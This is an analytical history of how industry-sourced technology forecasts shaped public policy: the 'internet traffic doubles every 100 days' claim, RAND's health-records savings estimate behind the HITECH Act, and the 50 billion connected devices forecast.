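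The teleworking target had a number and a year, so it could be checked. European surveys at the end of the decade came close to ten million only by counting people who occasionally worked away from the office, a generous reading of "teleworking jobs".

A second group of advisers, under the economist Luc Soete, told the Commission in 1997 that the debate had concentrated on technology and markets and neglected work, skills and social exclusion. Bangemann drew more criticism in 1999, when he accepted a post at Telefónica before his successor as commissioner had taken over. The member states took him to the European Court of Justice, and he agreed to wait before taking the job. The job offer came five years after his report, and under Carpenter and Moss's standard it does not prove capture.

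### The 100-day claim and its footnotes

In July 1997 the American government issued a policy framework for the internet that called for private leadership and little regulation. The Commerce Department published evidence in support of it in April 1998, in *The Emerging Digital Economy*. The report's introduction conceded that reliable economy-wide statistics were hard to find and that company examples would have to do. One of these examples was the claim that traffic on the internet "has been doubling every 100 days."

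Later accounts disagree about the source. TaoSecurity's blog post *Words Matter* attributes the claim to a December 1997 telephone interview with John Osborn of the market research firm JD Power. But the endnotes cite that interview in note 88, in support of a projection about buying cars online. Note 6, which supports the traffic sentence, cites a 1997 white paper by the software firm Inktomi and adds that the paper used data from UUNET, one of the largest operators of the long-distance lines, or backbones, that carry internet traffic.

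Six pages after the first statement, the department wrote that UUNET "estimates that Internet traffic doubles every 100 days", citing the same white paper in note 27. A reader could easily have taken the two passages for a general fact and a company's confirmation of it, although both came from Inktomi. The second wording is more careful because it presents the figure as an estimate and attributes it to UUNET.

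Inktomi's paper was called *Traffic server: Large scale network caches provide more bandwidth for your money*. A cache stores copies of popular web pages near the people who read them, so the same page does not have to cross the country thousands of times. Inktomi sold caches, and a network manager who expected traffic to grow twelvefold in a year had a good reason to buy one.

The paper credited the claim to Mike O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who worked at AT&T's research laboratories and later at the University of Minnesota, spent years tracing what O'Dell had said. He set out the record in *off-topic* (Odlyzko, 2010), a message to a mailing list of network operators. O'Dell said in a May 2000 talk that the capacity of UUNET's network doubled every four months. At the end of that year he wrote that traffic was doubling every year while capacity grew eightfold.

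Capacity is the most traffic a network's lines can carry. An operator can double it in an afternoon by switching on a second line, but traffic may not grow as much. In May 1998 Britain's academic network, JANET, doubled its link to the United States and announced that use of the new capacity was "brisk". Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. On weekdays the link had been nearly 60% full before the change and was about a third full afterwards.

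Odlyzko (2010) concluded that O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had mostly meant capacity rather than traffic, and only UUNET's capacity. Sidgmore said at a 1998 conference that UUNET was gaining market share while the rest of the industry grew more slowly. When Robert Lucky, an experienced telecommunications researcher, asked him there about traffic, Sidgmore answered about capacity, and neither man noticed the difference.

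Other people remembered the claim differently. Jessica Yu, a network engineer, recalled that it concerned UUNET's own traffic over a certain period. Several operators remembered O'Dell saying that traffic doubled every nine months, which means it grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year, and by one account he remembered this too. Odlyzko had never seen that figure in any document. According to the earliest study by Coffman and Odlyzko, Inktomi's evidence for the wider claim ended in 1996, so it was more than a year old when the Commerce Department stated the claim in the present tense.

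The department based its case for light regulation and against special taxes on internet commerce on the general idea that the internet was growing quickly, and that case did not depend on the number. According to the Minnesota Daily's *Internet revolution reaches more people with each day* (1998), President Clinton already supported a bill for a three-year moratorium on new internet taxes. Congress passed the bill that October.

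### What doubling every 100 days means

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.6-fold in a year and about 25,000-fold in four years, compared with 16-fold in four years if it doubles annually. One operator who answered Odlyzko's 2010 query worked out for himself the annual growth implied by 100-day doubling and said that traffic in 2000 had grown at nothing like that rate.

Figures in the Commerce Department's own report gave reason to doubt the traffic claim. Fewer than 40 million people worldwide used the internet in 1996, according to the report, and more than 100 million did at the end of 1997. If users multiplied by 2.5 and traffic by 12.6, the average user's traffic must have grown fivefold in a year. Yet households most commonly connected through modems that, according to the report, took 46 minutes to download a three-and-a-half-minute video. The number of computers connected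 to the internet rose by only about half between July 1996 and July 1997.

In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko extended the calculation using the popular version of the claim, that traffic doubled every three months. He started from the end of 1994, when American backbones carried about 15 terabytes a month (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). Six years of such growth would have multiplied traffic by nearly 17 million. Divided among a generous estimate of 500 million users, that would have been 1.5 million bits a second for each user around the clock. Most users had modems that ran at 28,000 bits a second at best, and they typically used them for less than an hour a day.

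The 100-day version is slower and gives about 360,000 bits a second by the same method, which is still more than ten times what those modems could carry. Anyone could have found this with simple arithmetic, but the claimed total was only surprising in early 1998 and took a few years of compounding to become obviously absurd.

### What Coffman and Odlyzko measured

K. G. Coffman and Odlyzko were already working on an estimate when the Commerce Department published its figure. Their paper, *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998), reported that traffic on the public internet was growing by about 100% a year. They too worked for a company with an interest in the answer, AT&T, which sold both telephone calls and internet service, so their result deserves trust more for its method than for their employer's reputation.

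No single body counted the traffic, so Coffman and Odlyzko estimated it in three ways. The first estimate started with about 20 million home accounts, each online for 25 hours a month and downloading an average of 5,000 bits a second, which together made roughly 1,000 terabytes a month. Because offices had more computers than homes, Coffman and Odlyzko expected total traffic of at least 2,000 terabytes a month.

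Their second method used the public exchange points where networks hand traffic to each other. These carried 1,200 terabytes a month in December 1997. The two researchers guessed that half of all traffic never left its original provider's network, and that 40% of the rest passed through private connections. The public exchanges would then have carried 30% of all traffic, which implied a total of 4,000 terabytes a month.

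The third method used figures from the telephone company MCI, which said it carried 170 terabytes a week and had 20% to 30% of the market. Those figures imply total traffic of 2,500 to 3,700 terabytes a month. The three estimates are of the same order of magnitude, although each relies on at least one guess.

Their 2001 paper combines the estimates with the exact records that existed up to 1994. The last column below shows what traffic would have been from December 1996 onwards at the Commerce Department's pace.

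| December | Traffic on US backbones, terabytes a month | At a doubling every 100 days from 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 8.3 | |
| 1994 | 16.3 | |
| 1995 | unknown | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | 37 million |

The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days was nearly true for two years. Between the end of 1994 and the end of 1996, traffic grew more than 90-fold, doubling about every 112 days. Millions of people were signing up, and web browsers had brought pictures, which take far more data than text. Traffic then went back to doubling roughly once a year, as it had in the early 1990s. By the end of 2000, a forecast based on the 100-day rate would have overstated traffic by a factor of more than a thousand.

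These estimates are rough. Coffman and Odlyzko use "doubling" for any annual growth between 70% and 150%. Their first paper puts traffic in the middle of 1996 at 1,800 terabytes a month, but their later one gives only 1,500 for that December. Jeffrey Young (2010), who had worked on MCI's internet service, also objected that the public exchanges were a poor guide to growth, because from about mid-1997 the largest networks preferred to connect to each other directly. If so, the second method would understate how fast total traffic was rising.

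Records from single networks do not have that weakness, and they support the slower rate. Traffic from the United States to the Swiss academic network grew by 88% a year between May 1996 and February 2001. Internet traffic on Telstra, the main Australian carrier, almost exactly doubled each year from 1997 to 2000. Even the higher estimates fall well short of the 12.6-fold annual growth in the claim. RHK, a consulting firm, estimated that traffic was roughly tripling each year. In 2001 Larry Roberts, who had helped design the internet's predecessor and was by then in the network equipment business, said it was quadrupling.

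### Who repeated it, and who kept quiet

The department posted its report online on 15 April 1998. A month later, *Internet Info for Real People* (1998), a column in Connecticut's Newtown Bee, noted that quotations from the report had spread quickly through the media and that the 100-day claim was the one that had caught on. According to TaoSecurity's post, Commerce officials used the claim in speech after speech. The government was now lending its authority to a figure from a firm that sold caches. A 1999 claim about how much electricity the internet used spread in a similar way.

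Reed Hundt, who had chaired the FCC until 1997, wrote in a book published in 2000 that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. In the autumn of 2000 James Crowe, the head of Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic doubled every three or four months. He offered this as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand for several years. Level 3 was building fibre networks and would benefit from such a shortage.

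Odlyzko divided the replies to his 2010 query into two camps, in a summary that Young quoted in full. People who had entered the business late, or worked for small providers, tended to believe the claim, and some had seen their own traffic grow that fast. Veterans at the large networks had decided by the late 1990s that it was false, but did not say so in public. Some felt it would be disloyal to criticise a member of a small profession in front of outsiders. Managers at Genuity, another backbone operator, feared that if they reported slower growth, customers would think the company was losing ground.

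The claim was also useful inside companies, because nobody examined an expansion plan closely when they believed the internet was growing so fast. AT&T's internet service told customers that traffic was growing tenfold a year, while Coffman and Odlyzko, who worked at the same company, were publishing estimates that it was doubling each year. Customers noticed the discrepancy at the end of 2000, and the service's managers called in Odlyzko, who persuaded them that his figure was right. Many of them seemed disappointed. AT&T's traffic was growing fourfold a year, so by his figures its market share was doubling, but the belief that it was falling behind had helped them obtain money.

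### The telecommunications crash

Telecommunications shares collapsed from 2000, and companies that had laid fibre across the country went bankrupt. The 100-day claim may be partly to blame. The Economist, quoted in a TaoSecurity post, reported Odlyzko's estimate that companies had spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in America and another $50 billion elsewhere. It also reported that between 1998 and 2002 the amount of fibre in the ground grew fivefold and better equipment let each strand carry 100 times as much, so capacity grew 500-fold while demand grew only fourfold.

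The fourfold figure is lower than the sixteenfold growth that doubling every year would give, perhaps because it includes telephone calls and companies' private lines, which grew much more slowly. The hundredfold increase in capacity is a bigger problem for the accusation, because most of it came from better equipment at the ends of the fibre. A company that had forecast traffic perfectly and laid only the fibre it needed would still have faced falling prices as its rivals upgraded their equipment.

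Odlyzko has been more cautious in some papers than in others about the myth's effect on share prices. In *Internet growth* he wrote that it "surely helped" to inflate the price of optical networking shares and may have helped to inflate technology shares in general. In the summary of his 2003 paper, *Internet Traffic Growth*, he stated without qualification that such myths inflated the bubble. In *Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences* (2010) he argued that the authorities who might have restrained a bubble were often among the most gullible, and acted as cheerleaders.

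That last charge fits the Commerce Department, but it is much harder to show that its report influenced investors. They could hear the same claim from UUNET's executives at conferences. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 had also opened markets to new companies, and capital was cheap. WorldCom, UUNET's owner, collapsed in 2002 after an accounting fraud that hid its costs. Traffic kept doubling through 2000, so the crash did not follow a sudden fall in its growth. Coffman and Odlyzko think that investors finally noticed how far capacity exceeded traffic.

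Odlyzko also concedes that the exaggeration did some good. It persuaded telephone engineers, who were used to growth of 10% a year, to plan differently, although an accurate figure of 100% should have been enough. He also describes a technical harm that is less familiar than the financial losses. Engineers who expected a permanent shortage of capacity worked on ways to ration it, when users mostly wanted fast responses on nearly empty lines.

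### Why nobody could look it up

Until 1995 the claim would have been easy to check, because the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, paid for the main American backbone, NSFNET, and published how much traffic it carried. After NSFNET closed, only the exchange points reported their totals, according to Dave Siegel, whom Steve G. (1998) quoted on the network operators' mailing list that September. CAIDA, a group that measures the internet, wrote in its notes on the affair that there had been "no real data since 1995" because providers would not release any. Congress also closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and so lost staff who could have looked for the data.

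The FCC collected and published the number of minutes that Americans spent on long-distance calls, so Coffman and Odlyzko could take the 1997 figure, about 40 billion interstate minutes a month, from a table. No agency asked internet providers for equivalent figures. The best numbers on internet traffic are probably those the Justice Department gathered in 2000, when it reviewed WorldCom's plan to merge with its rival Sprint, but they remain confidential.

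## The health records savings forecast and the 2009 US stimulus law

The Commerce Department had no official traffic data to check the 100-day claim against. Congress was better able to check a forecast in 2009, when it decided to pay doctors and hospitals to replace paper files with electronic health records. The best-known forecast of the savings had a published method, which Congress's own budget analysts had criticized in detail nine months earlier.

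### RAND's estimate

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, began studying medical records software in 2003. In 2005 Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues estimated in *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care* that the software could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year, when the country was spending about $1.7 trillion a year on health care. Cerner and General Electric, which sold records systems, paid for the research along with Hewlett-Packard, Johnson & Johnson and Xerox.

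The team estimated that 20% to 25% of hospitals and 15% to 20% of doctors' offices had electronic health record systems. They assumed that adoption would reach 90% after 15 years, based on how complex technology had spread in other industries. They then collected the savings that earlier users had reported. Girosi, Meili and Scoville (2005) sorted these into ten kinds, five in hospitals and five outside them, in the technical volume, *Extrapolating Evidence of Health Information Technology Savings and Costs*. Reports of the same saving often varied widely, so the team ran the model many times with values drawn from the reported range, scaled the results up to the whole country and published the average.

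At 90% adoption, the model gave efficiency savings of $77 billion a year, including $35 billion from patients leaving hospital sooner and $14 billion from nurses spending less time on administration. Avoiding harmful drug reactions added about $4.5 billion, bringing the total to the widely quoted $81 billion. The savings would grow slowly, reaching $21 billion in the fifth year and averaging $42 billion a year over all 15 years.

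Over the same period, hospitals would spend about $98 billion on the systems and doctors' offices about $17 billion, for a combined cost of just under $8 billion a year. Hillestad's briefing that September, *Can Information Technology Transform Health Care* (2005), included $6 billion for connecting the systems and put the yearly cost at about $10 billion. Girosi and colleagues calculated that savings would be five times the costs, so the investment would pay off even if much of the savings never appeared.

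The $77 billion was an estimate of potential savings. The team wrote that their figures were "not predictions of what will happen but of what could happen" if the systems could exchange data, providers used them effectively and health care itself changed in appropriate ways. But they also compared health care with telecommunications and retailing, where computers had helped to raise productivity by several per cent a year, and they ended by urging the government to act at once, so a hurried reader would remember the number and the advice rather than the conditions.

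### The studies that found no benefit

Some hospitals had installed records software and saved nothing, or had done worse than before. The team wrote that it "chose to interpret reported evidence of negative or no effect" of the technology "as likely being attributable to ineffective or not-yet-effective implementation". The model therefore based its savings estimates on the places where the software had worked.

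Suppose ten hospitals install the same program. Four save $1 million a year each and six save nothing, so the average saving is $400,000. Multiplying $1 million by the number of hospitals in the country would give a total 2.5 times the actual savings. The $1 million is still a fair estimate of what each hospital could save if all of them did as well as the best four.

Hillestad and colleagues had reasons to think their estimate was cautious. They left out some possible savings, such as lower malpractice costs, and did not report values above the average. RAND later added that it had required more than one source of evidence for every benefit it counted. These precautions lowered the estimate, but the evidence still excluded hospitals where the software had failed.

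In January 2005 a second estimate seemed to confirm the first. The Center for Information Technology Leadership (CITL), a nonprofit research group in Massachusetts, put the annual savings from nationwide exchange of records at up to $77.8 billion. CITL's sponsors included Microsoft, Google and Siemens, according to KFF Health News' *Washington Post Examines Lobbying Efforts of Health Information Technology Industry*, and it had formed an alliance with the Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society (HIMSS), an industry body that campaigned for national adoption. Congressional auditors found in GAO's *Health and Human Services' Estimate of Health Care Cost Savings* (2005) that the health department's own early estimate rested mainly on two CITL studies.

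The near match between $77 billion and $78 billion was a coincidence. RAND mostly counted savings inside hospitals and doctors' offices, while CITL deliberately excluded those savings and counted only the gains from sharing data between them.

### The Budget Office's objections

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed laws for Congress, reviewed both studies in May 2008 at the request of the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee. Its *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology* concluded that the studies appeared to "significantly overstate" the savings that legislation would bring.

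Its analysts objected first that RAND had not accounted for how Americans pay for health care. Most doctors earn a fee for each service, so a doctor who uses the software to avoid a duplicate test may lose income. Second, they said that leaving out the unfavourable studies clearly biased any estimate of the actual effect. Third, they objected that RAND had compared its forecast with a scenario in which adoption stayed at the 2004 level, although providers were already buying the systems without a new law.

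The analysts then examined the individual savings. RAND had based the largest, from shorter hospital stays, on three studies. Two covered a single hospital each and reported reductions of 5% and 30%. The third used data from 1996, when insurers were already pressing hospitals to discharge patients early. RAND also assumed that a stay one-tenth shorter would cost one-tenth less, but if the software shortens a stay by speeding up tests, the hospital still pays for the tests. RAND based its drug savings partly on an estimate for one vendor's electronic prescribing product. In a small practice, the person who fetches the paper charts usually also handles appointments and bills, so eliminating the charts does not save a salary.

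RAND circulated a reply, *Some Concerns About the CBO Study on Evidence of HIT Costs*, in which its researchers said they had published their models and data and invited the Budget Office to rerun them with other assumptions. They conceded that they had left out a few cases of harm, mostly errors, and wrote that they assumed the systems involved "will not proliferate". They also complained that the Budget Office had not tried to put a value on better health.

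Peter Orszag, director of the Congressional Budget Office, replied on his blog in *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008). He wrote that his office was concerned about the questions the study was designed to answer and how people had used the answer in the policy debate, not about RAND's openness, peer review or industry funding. The choice of question benefited the sponsors, because a study of what perfect use of health IT could save was bound to produce a larger number than a study of what a law would save.

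### From the campaign to the statute

The Obama-Biden campaign had already used the figure by then. *Barack Obama and Joe Biden's Plan to Lower Health Care Costs* promised to invest $10 billion a year in electronic records for five years, and cited RAND's savings estimate of "up to $77 billion" a year in the same paragraph. The campaign included the full $77 billion in a larger total, from which it derived its promise to lower premiums by up to $2,500 a year for a typical family.

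The nonpartisan fact-checking project FactCheck.org examined the promise in June 2008. *Obama's Inflated Health 'Savings'* (Henig and Robertson, 2008) pointed out that Obama had promised the savings by the end of his first term, but RAND's model did not reach $77 billion until 2019. Hillestad told FactCheck.org that he was "not real confident" of 90% adoption even by then, and that the $77 billion did not subtract the cost of maintaining the systems. David Cutler, a Harvard economist who advised the campaign, explained that the $2,500 came from dividing the national total by the population and multiplying by four. It therefore included savings that would go to employers, insurers and the government.

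Congress passed the programme in February 2009 as the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, part of the economic stimulus law. Doctors who made "meaningful use" of certified software could receive $40,000 to $65,000, and hospitals several million dollars. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, would later cut its payments to those who did not comply.

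RAND's savings forecast does not appear in the documents most closely tied to the law. In a January 2009 summary, House staff claimed $10 billion in savings for the government and took their adoption forecast from the Congressional Budget Office. Pete Stark, the congressman who wrote the Medicare incentives, also cited the Budget Office when he explained the law's purpose in *Congressional Intent for the HITECH Act* (2010).

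The Congressional Budget Office (2009) estimated far more modest benefits than the campaign had claimed. It expected the bonuses, less penalties, to cost $30 billion by 2019. About 70% of hospitals would have adopted health records software by then instead of 45%, and about 90% of doctors instead of 65%. Health spending would be about 0.3% lower, and the federal deficit $15.5 billion higher over the period. The office also expected almost every provider to adopt the software within 25 years even without the law, so the subsidy's benefit would shrink over time.

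| Estimate | Who paid | What it was compared with | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillestad and colleagues, 2005 | Five companies, two of them sellers of records systems | Adoption fixed at its 2004 level | $77 billion a year after 15 years, or $81 billion with drug safety |
| CITL, 2005 | A nonprofit with technology company sponsors | Little or no use of information technology | Up to $78 billion a year |
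| Congressional Budget Office, 2009 | Congress | What providers would do without the law | 0.3% of health spending, about $8 billion in a year like 2013 |

So Congress had an independent estimate and passed the law knowing that it would add to the deficit. *Obama's Digital Records Plan No Panacea* (Spak, 2009) reports that President Obama nevertheless said in March 2009, after signing the law, that electronic records would save about $80 billion a year. The New York Times' *Electronic Records Systems Have Not Reduced Health Costs, Report Says* (2013) credits RAND's study with helping to persuade Congress and the administration. That is plausible, but the study was not the only influence. President Bush had called for digital records in 2004, and both chambers had worked on bills before the 2008 election.

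The industry also lobbied directly. In December 2008 the head of HIMSS asked President-elect Obama for at least $25 billion. *Digital records a boon to firms selling systems*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reported that Glen Tullman, chief executive of the records company Allscripts, had advised Obama's campaign on health technology. After the law passed, Allscripts invited doctors to collect their part of a $19 billion government "giveaway". Its annual sales rose from $548 million in 2009 to about $1.44 billion in 2012, partly through acquisitions.

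### IBM's jobs forecast

Because the law was meant as a stimulus, its supporters also needed a forecast of jobs. Sam Palmisano, IBM's chief executive, gave one to Obama's transition team. In January 2009 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies, published the analysis as *The Digital Road to Recovery*. It estimated that investing $30 billion, split equally between broadband, health records and a computerised electricity grid, would create or keep about 949,000 jobs for a year, including 212,000 from health records. IBM sold equipment and services in all three areas.

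The total included people who would install the systems, people at their suppliers, and people whose jobs would come from these workers spending their wages. Economists can't count the last group and can only estimate it with a multiplier like the one used to produce the forecast. ITIF also assumed that the money would be spent in a single year, but HITECH's was not. The Budget Office's table shows no bonus payments in 2009 or 2010 and $4.2 billion in 2011, after unemployment had peaked. Stark had planned for payments to begin in 2013 but agreed to 2011 because the new administration wanted the money paid out sooner.

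The jobs forecast was also in tension with RAND's savings forecast, because much of the $77 billion would come from needing fewer hours of work from nurses and clerks. A programme can create work while hospitals install the software and save labour afterwards, but a politician who quotes both numbers needs to say which years each one covers.

### RAND looks again

In January 2013 two RAND researchers who had not worked on the 2005 study, Arthur Kellermann and Spencer Jones, reported that the savings had not appeared. Annual health spending had grown from about $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion, and research on the effects of records software was mixed.

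The widely reported $800 billion rise in health spending is weak evidence against the forecast, because RAND predicted only that spending would be lower than it would otherwise have been. An ageing population and new treatments would have raised it in any case. Even if everything had gone to plan, the model's saving in the tenth year would have been $59 billion, about 2% of the $2.8 trillion national total and too little to be noticeable in it. Studies of hospitals and practices that used the software are stronger evidence, and most of them failed to show the promised gains.

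Kellermann and Jones (2013), in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises*, found that none of the conditions in the 2005 paper had been met. Only about 40% of doctors and 27% of hospitals had at least a basic system. Systems from different companies could not exchange records. Kellermann and Jones compared them to frequent flier cards, which work with one airline, and said they should have been like bank cards. Many products mainly supported billing, and doctors found them hard to use. Hospitals had not reorganised their work around the software, and most providers still earned a fee for each service.

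In 2013, RAND researchers concluded that the fault lay in the design and use of the systems, not in RAND's 2005 analysis, and that the predicted benefits should follow once the conditions for them were met. The New York Times reported a larger concession, that RAND now considered its $81 billion estimate overstated. The researchers' defence has the same weakness as the original method. The 2005 team attributed failures to poor implementation and set them aside, and the 2013 researchers explained the disappointing national results the same way. If every failure counts as poor implementation, no result could show that the estimate was wrong.

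The explanation has some support. The Budget Office had noted that the best results came from organisations such as Kaiser Permanente, which runs both an insurance plan and hospitals and so keeps what it saves. But this was known in 2008, and it was a reason to expect much less from other organisations.

### Costs, quality and doctors' time

Hospital adoption eventually reached the level RAND had assumed. By 2019, after the government had paid out more than $35 billion, about 96% of hospitals and about 72% of office doctors had certified software. The Budget Office had forecast higher adoption among doctors than hospitals. RAND expected three-quarters of the efficiency savings to come from hospitals, so the savings should have become visible there.

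Economists have not found savings on that scale. Leila Agha studied Medicare patients at hospitals that adopted the software between 1998 and 2005, and found that bills rose by about 1.3% at first and that no savings had appeared five years later. Her data predate HITECH and cover early systems. ThinkAdvisor's *Digital Records May Not Cut Health Costs, Study Cautions* (2012) summarised a survey in which doctors with computerised records ordered outpatient tests at 18% of visits, compared with 12.9% for doctors using paper. David Brailer, who had been Bush's health technology coordinator, objected that this was only a correlation. Doctors who order many tests may also be more likely to buy computers. Still, RAND's model had assumed that the number of tests would fall.

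The evidence on quality is better, though it took years to appear. Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein reported in 2018 that hospitals with more electronic functions at first had slightly higher death rates among Medicare patients, but that these rates fell as the systems matured. Small and non-teaching hospitals gained most. The study was not a randomised trial, but the pattern is consistent with staff needing time to learn a system.

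The software has given doctors more desk work. RAND's *Researchers Propose Changes to Improve Research About Health Information Technology* (2015) noted that doctors in the Veterans Health Administration, an early adopter that the Budget Office had cited as a success, took longer to write their notes electronically than on paper. Sinsky and colleagues (2016) observed 57 American doctors, who spent nearly two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients. The RAND model had assumed that doctors would lose 15% of their productivity during the first three months and none after that.

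In 2021, Holmgren and colleagues compared clinics that used the same company's health records system. American clinicians spent about 90 minutes a day in it, while those in other countries spent about 60, so the software alone does not explain the extra time. American payment rules, which require doctors to justify each charge in writing, probably account for part of the difference.

### What happened to safety

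RAND's model included safety benefits but not safety harms. It estimated that ordering drugs by computer could prevent 200,000 harmful drug reactions a year in hospitals and two million outside them. In a footnote, Hillestad and colleagues acknowledged a 2005 study by Ross Koppel and others that found a computerised ordering system had caused medication errors, but they assumed that modern, carefully designed systems would not cause them.

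In the two years to February 2010, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received 260 reports of health software malfunctions that could have harmed patients. The reports included 44 injuries and six deaths. Reporting was voluntary, so nobody knew the total number of cases. The FDA considered records software to be a medical device, but did not enforce its rules on the companies that sold it.

The health department then asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body of experts, to study the question. Its report, *Health IT and Patient Safety*, appeared in November 2011, after the first bonus payments had gone out. The committee could not estimate how many patients the software had harmed, partly because some vendors' contracts shifted liability to hospitals and stopped them from sharing details of faults. It recommended that vendors be required to report deaths and injuries, and that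 Congress create an independent agency to investigate them, similar to the one that investigates air crashes. It also recommended that the FDA regulate the software if the industry made too little progress. One member, the physician Richard Cook, dissented because he wanted the FDA to treat the software as a high-risk device immediately.

Congress did not create the investigating agency. In December 2016 it passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed most records software and some programs that advise doctors on treatment from the legal definition of a medical device. Vendors had argued that device rules, written for products that rarely change, would delay updates and corrections. The law did address one of the Institute's complaints by barring vendors of certified software from silencing customers about safety problems. It also allowed the FDA to regulate some kinds of exempted software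 again if the agency finds them reasonably likely to cause serious harm.

The exemption for records relies on the government's certification programme to check the software. In May 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the larger vendors, paid $155 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had cheated to get its software certified. The test required the software to handle a standard set of drug codes, but the department alleged that the company had programmed in only the 16 codes that the testers would use. eClinicalWorks did not admit wrongdoing.

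## Connected devices, Industrie 4.0 and 5G, 2010 to 2020

### Fifty billion devices

In 2009 Ericsson, the Swedish maker of mobile network equipment, reviewed its strategy and decided to sell connections for machines as well as people. Miguel Blockstrand, an Ericsson manager, told IoT Global Network (2013) that the same review produced a vision of 50 billion devices on the internet by 2020. Chief executive Hans Vestberg gave shareholders the number in 2010, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Popular Internet of Things Forecast of 50 Billion Devices by 2020* (2016). Ericsson advertised the February 2011 launch of a service for connecting machines as paving the way for the 50 billion devices.

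The 50 billion figure covered phones and computers as well as the "internet of things" (IoT), meaning meters, cameras, cars and other objects that exchange data over a network. Under the heading "Numbers behind the number", Ericsson's white paper *More Than 50 Billion Connected Devices* (2011) lists what the world would contain in 2020: 3 billion people with money to spend on information services, 1.5 billion vehicles, 3 billion utility meters, and a cumulative 100 billion processors shipped. Ericsson did not add these up. It expected customers in rich markets to own five to ten devices each. If all 3 billion people did, they would have 15 to 30 billion, and the vehicles and meters would bring the total to between 19.5 and 34.5 billion. The rest of the 50 billion would have to come from the processors, but that count includes processors in machines already discarded.

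Cisco, the American maker of internet routers, reached the same number by another method. Its chief futurist, Dave Evans (2011), predicted 25 billion devices by 2015 and 50 billion by 2020 in *The Internet of Things*. He wrote in an endnote that he started with 500 million devices in 2003 and assumed that the internet doubles in size every 5.32 years. That gives about 1.2 billion devices in 2010 and 4.6 billion in 2020, less than a tenth of his forecast. His actual starting point, 12.5 billion devices in 2010, came from Cisco's own estimates. The doubling time came from Chinese researchers who had counted the networks that make up the internet, not the devices attached to them.

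Other forecasts were available in 2010. In June, Harbor Research's *Will There Really Be 50 Billion Connected Devices on the Internet?* questioned equipment suppliers' recent pronouncements, although Harbor was selling its own forecast of the same market. In August, the market research firm IMS Research said that the number of connected devices was about to pass 5 billion and forecast 22 billion by 2020, according to Cablefax's *Internet Connected Devices Set to Pass Five Billion Mark*.

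| Estimate | Devices in 2010 | Devices in 2020 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans, as printed | 12.5 billion | 50 billion | 4 times |
| Evans, by the method in his endnote | 1.2 billion | 4.6 billion | 3.7 times |
| IMS Research | 5 billion | 22 billion | 4.4 times |

The world had 21.7 billion active connected devices at the end of 2020, including 11.7 billion in the internet of things, according to IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020). IMS Research's forecast was almost exactly right, perhaps partly by luck, since each firm counts devices differently. Cisco had expected slower growth than IMS did. Most of the error in Cisco's forecast came from its starting count, which a sceptical reader could have questioned in 2011.

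Ericsson's forecast was least accurate for the part of the market it supplied. Hunn wrote in *Ericsson slashes cellular IoT device forecast by 20 billion* that the original forecast of 50 billion connected devices had included around 20 billion on mobile phone networks. Ericsson (2020) put the number on those networks at 1.7 billion.

### How the number reached officials

Ericsson presented its forecast of 50 billion connected devices directly to regulators. *Preparing for the Connected Devices Explosion* (Vuckovic, 2011), a company presentation at an event of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations telecommunications agency, repeated the figure and the list supporting it.

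In the United States, the number appeared in *Privacy & Security in a Connected World* (2015), a staff report by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. The report said "experts estimate" that there would be 25 billion connected devices that year and 50 billion by 2020, citing only Evans's paper. It therefore presented a four-year-old forecast as a current count. A year later, the highest estimate IEEE Spectrum could find was 17.6 billion.

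British officials had published a lower count from the same company a month earlier. In a speech in March 2014, the prime minister, David Cameron, had asked Sir Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, to review the technology, and had announced more money for research on it. The review, *The Internet of Things*, appeared that December and is also known as the Blackett Review. Walport's team took its then-current count of 14 billion objects from Cisco's running counter. The review listed ten estimates for 2020, ranging from 20 to 100 billion, including those of Cisco, Ericsson and IMS Research. It also warned that emerging technologies are subject to hype.

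This was a better way to use forecasts from interested parties than the FTC's, because readers could see how widely the forecasts differed. But the UK government's press release of the same day (UK Government, 2014) gave only the top of the range, "up to 100 billion". Officials used the number to show that the subject was important, and neither government calculated a budget from it.

Ericsson and Evans both later lowered their forecasts. Ericsson (2015) expected about 28 billion devices by 2021, and in 2016 Evans told IEEE Spectrum that he expected 30 billion by 2020. He was a little surprised that people still quoted the old figure, and thought they tended to fix on numbers that are hard to grasp.

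The number of connected devices will probably reach Evans's 50 billion eventually. *State of IoT 2025* (IoT Business News, 2025) reported that IoT Analytics expected 39 billion IoT devices in 2030. If the number of phones and computers stays near its 2020 level of 10 billion, the combined total would reach 50 billion about ten years late.

### The default password

Both governments knew about the security risk. Walport's team described a hacker who had been able to shout at a sleeping child through a baby monitor, partly because the owner had never changed its default password. They also cited research by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which estimated that simple security standards could defeat at least 80% of successful cyberattacks. Yet they advised ministers to keep legislation to the minimum needed to help the technology spread. The FTC staff warned that criminals could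 use insecure devices to attack other systems, but called a law specific to connected devices premature, citing the great potential for innovation. They instead asked Congress for a general data security law, which it did not pass.

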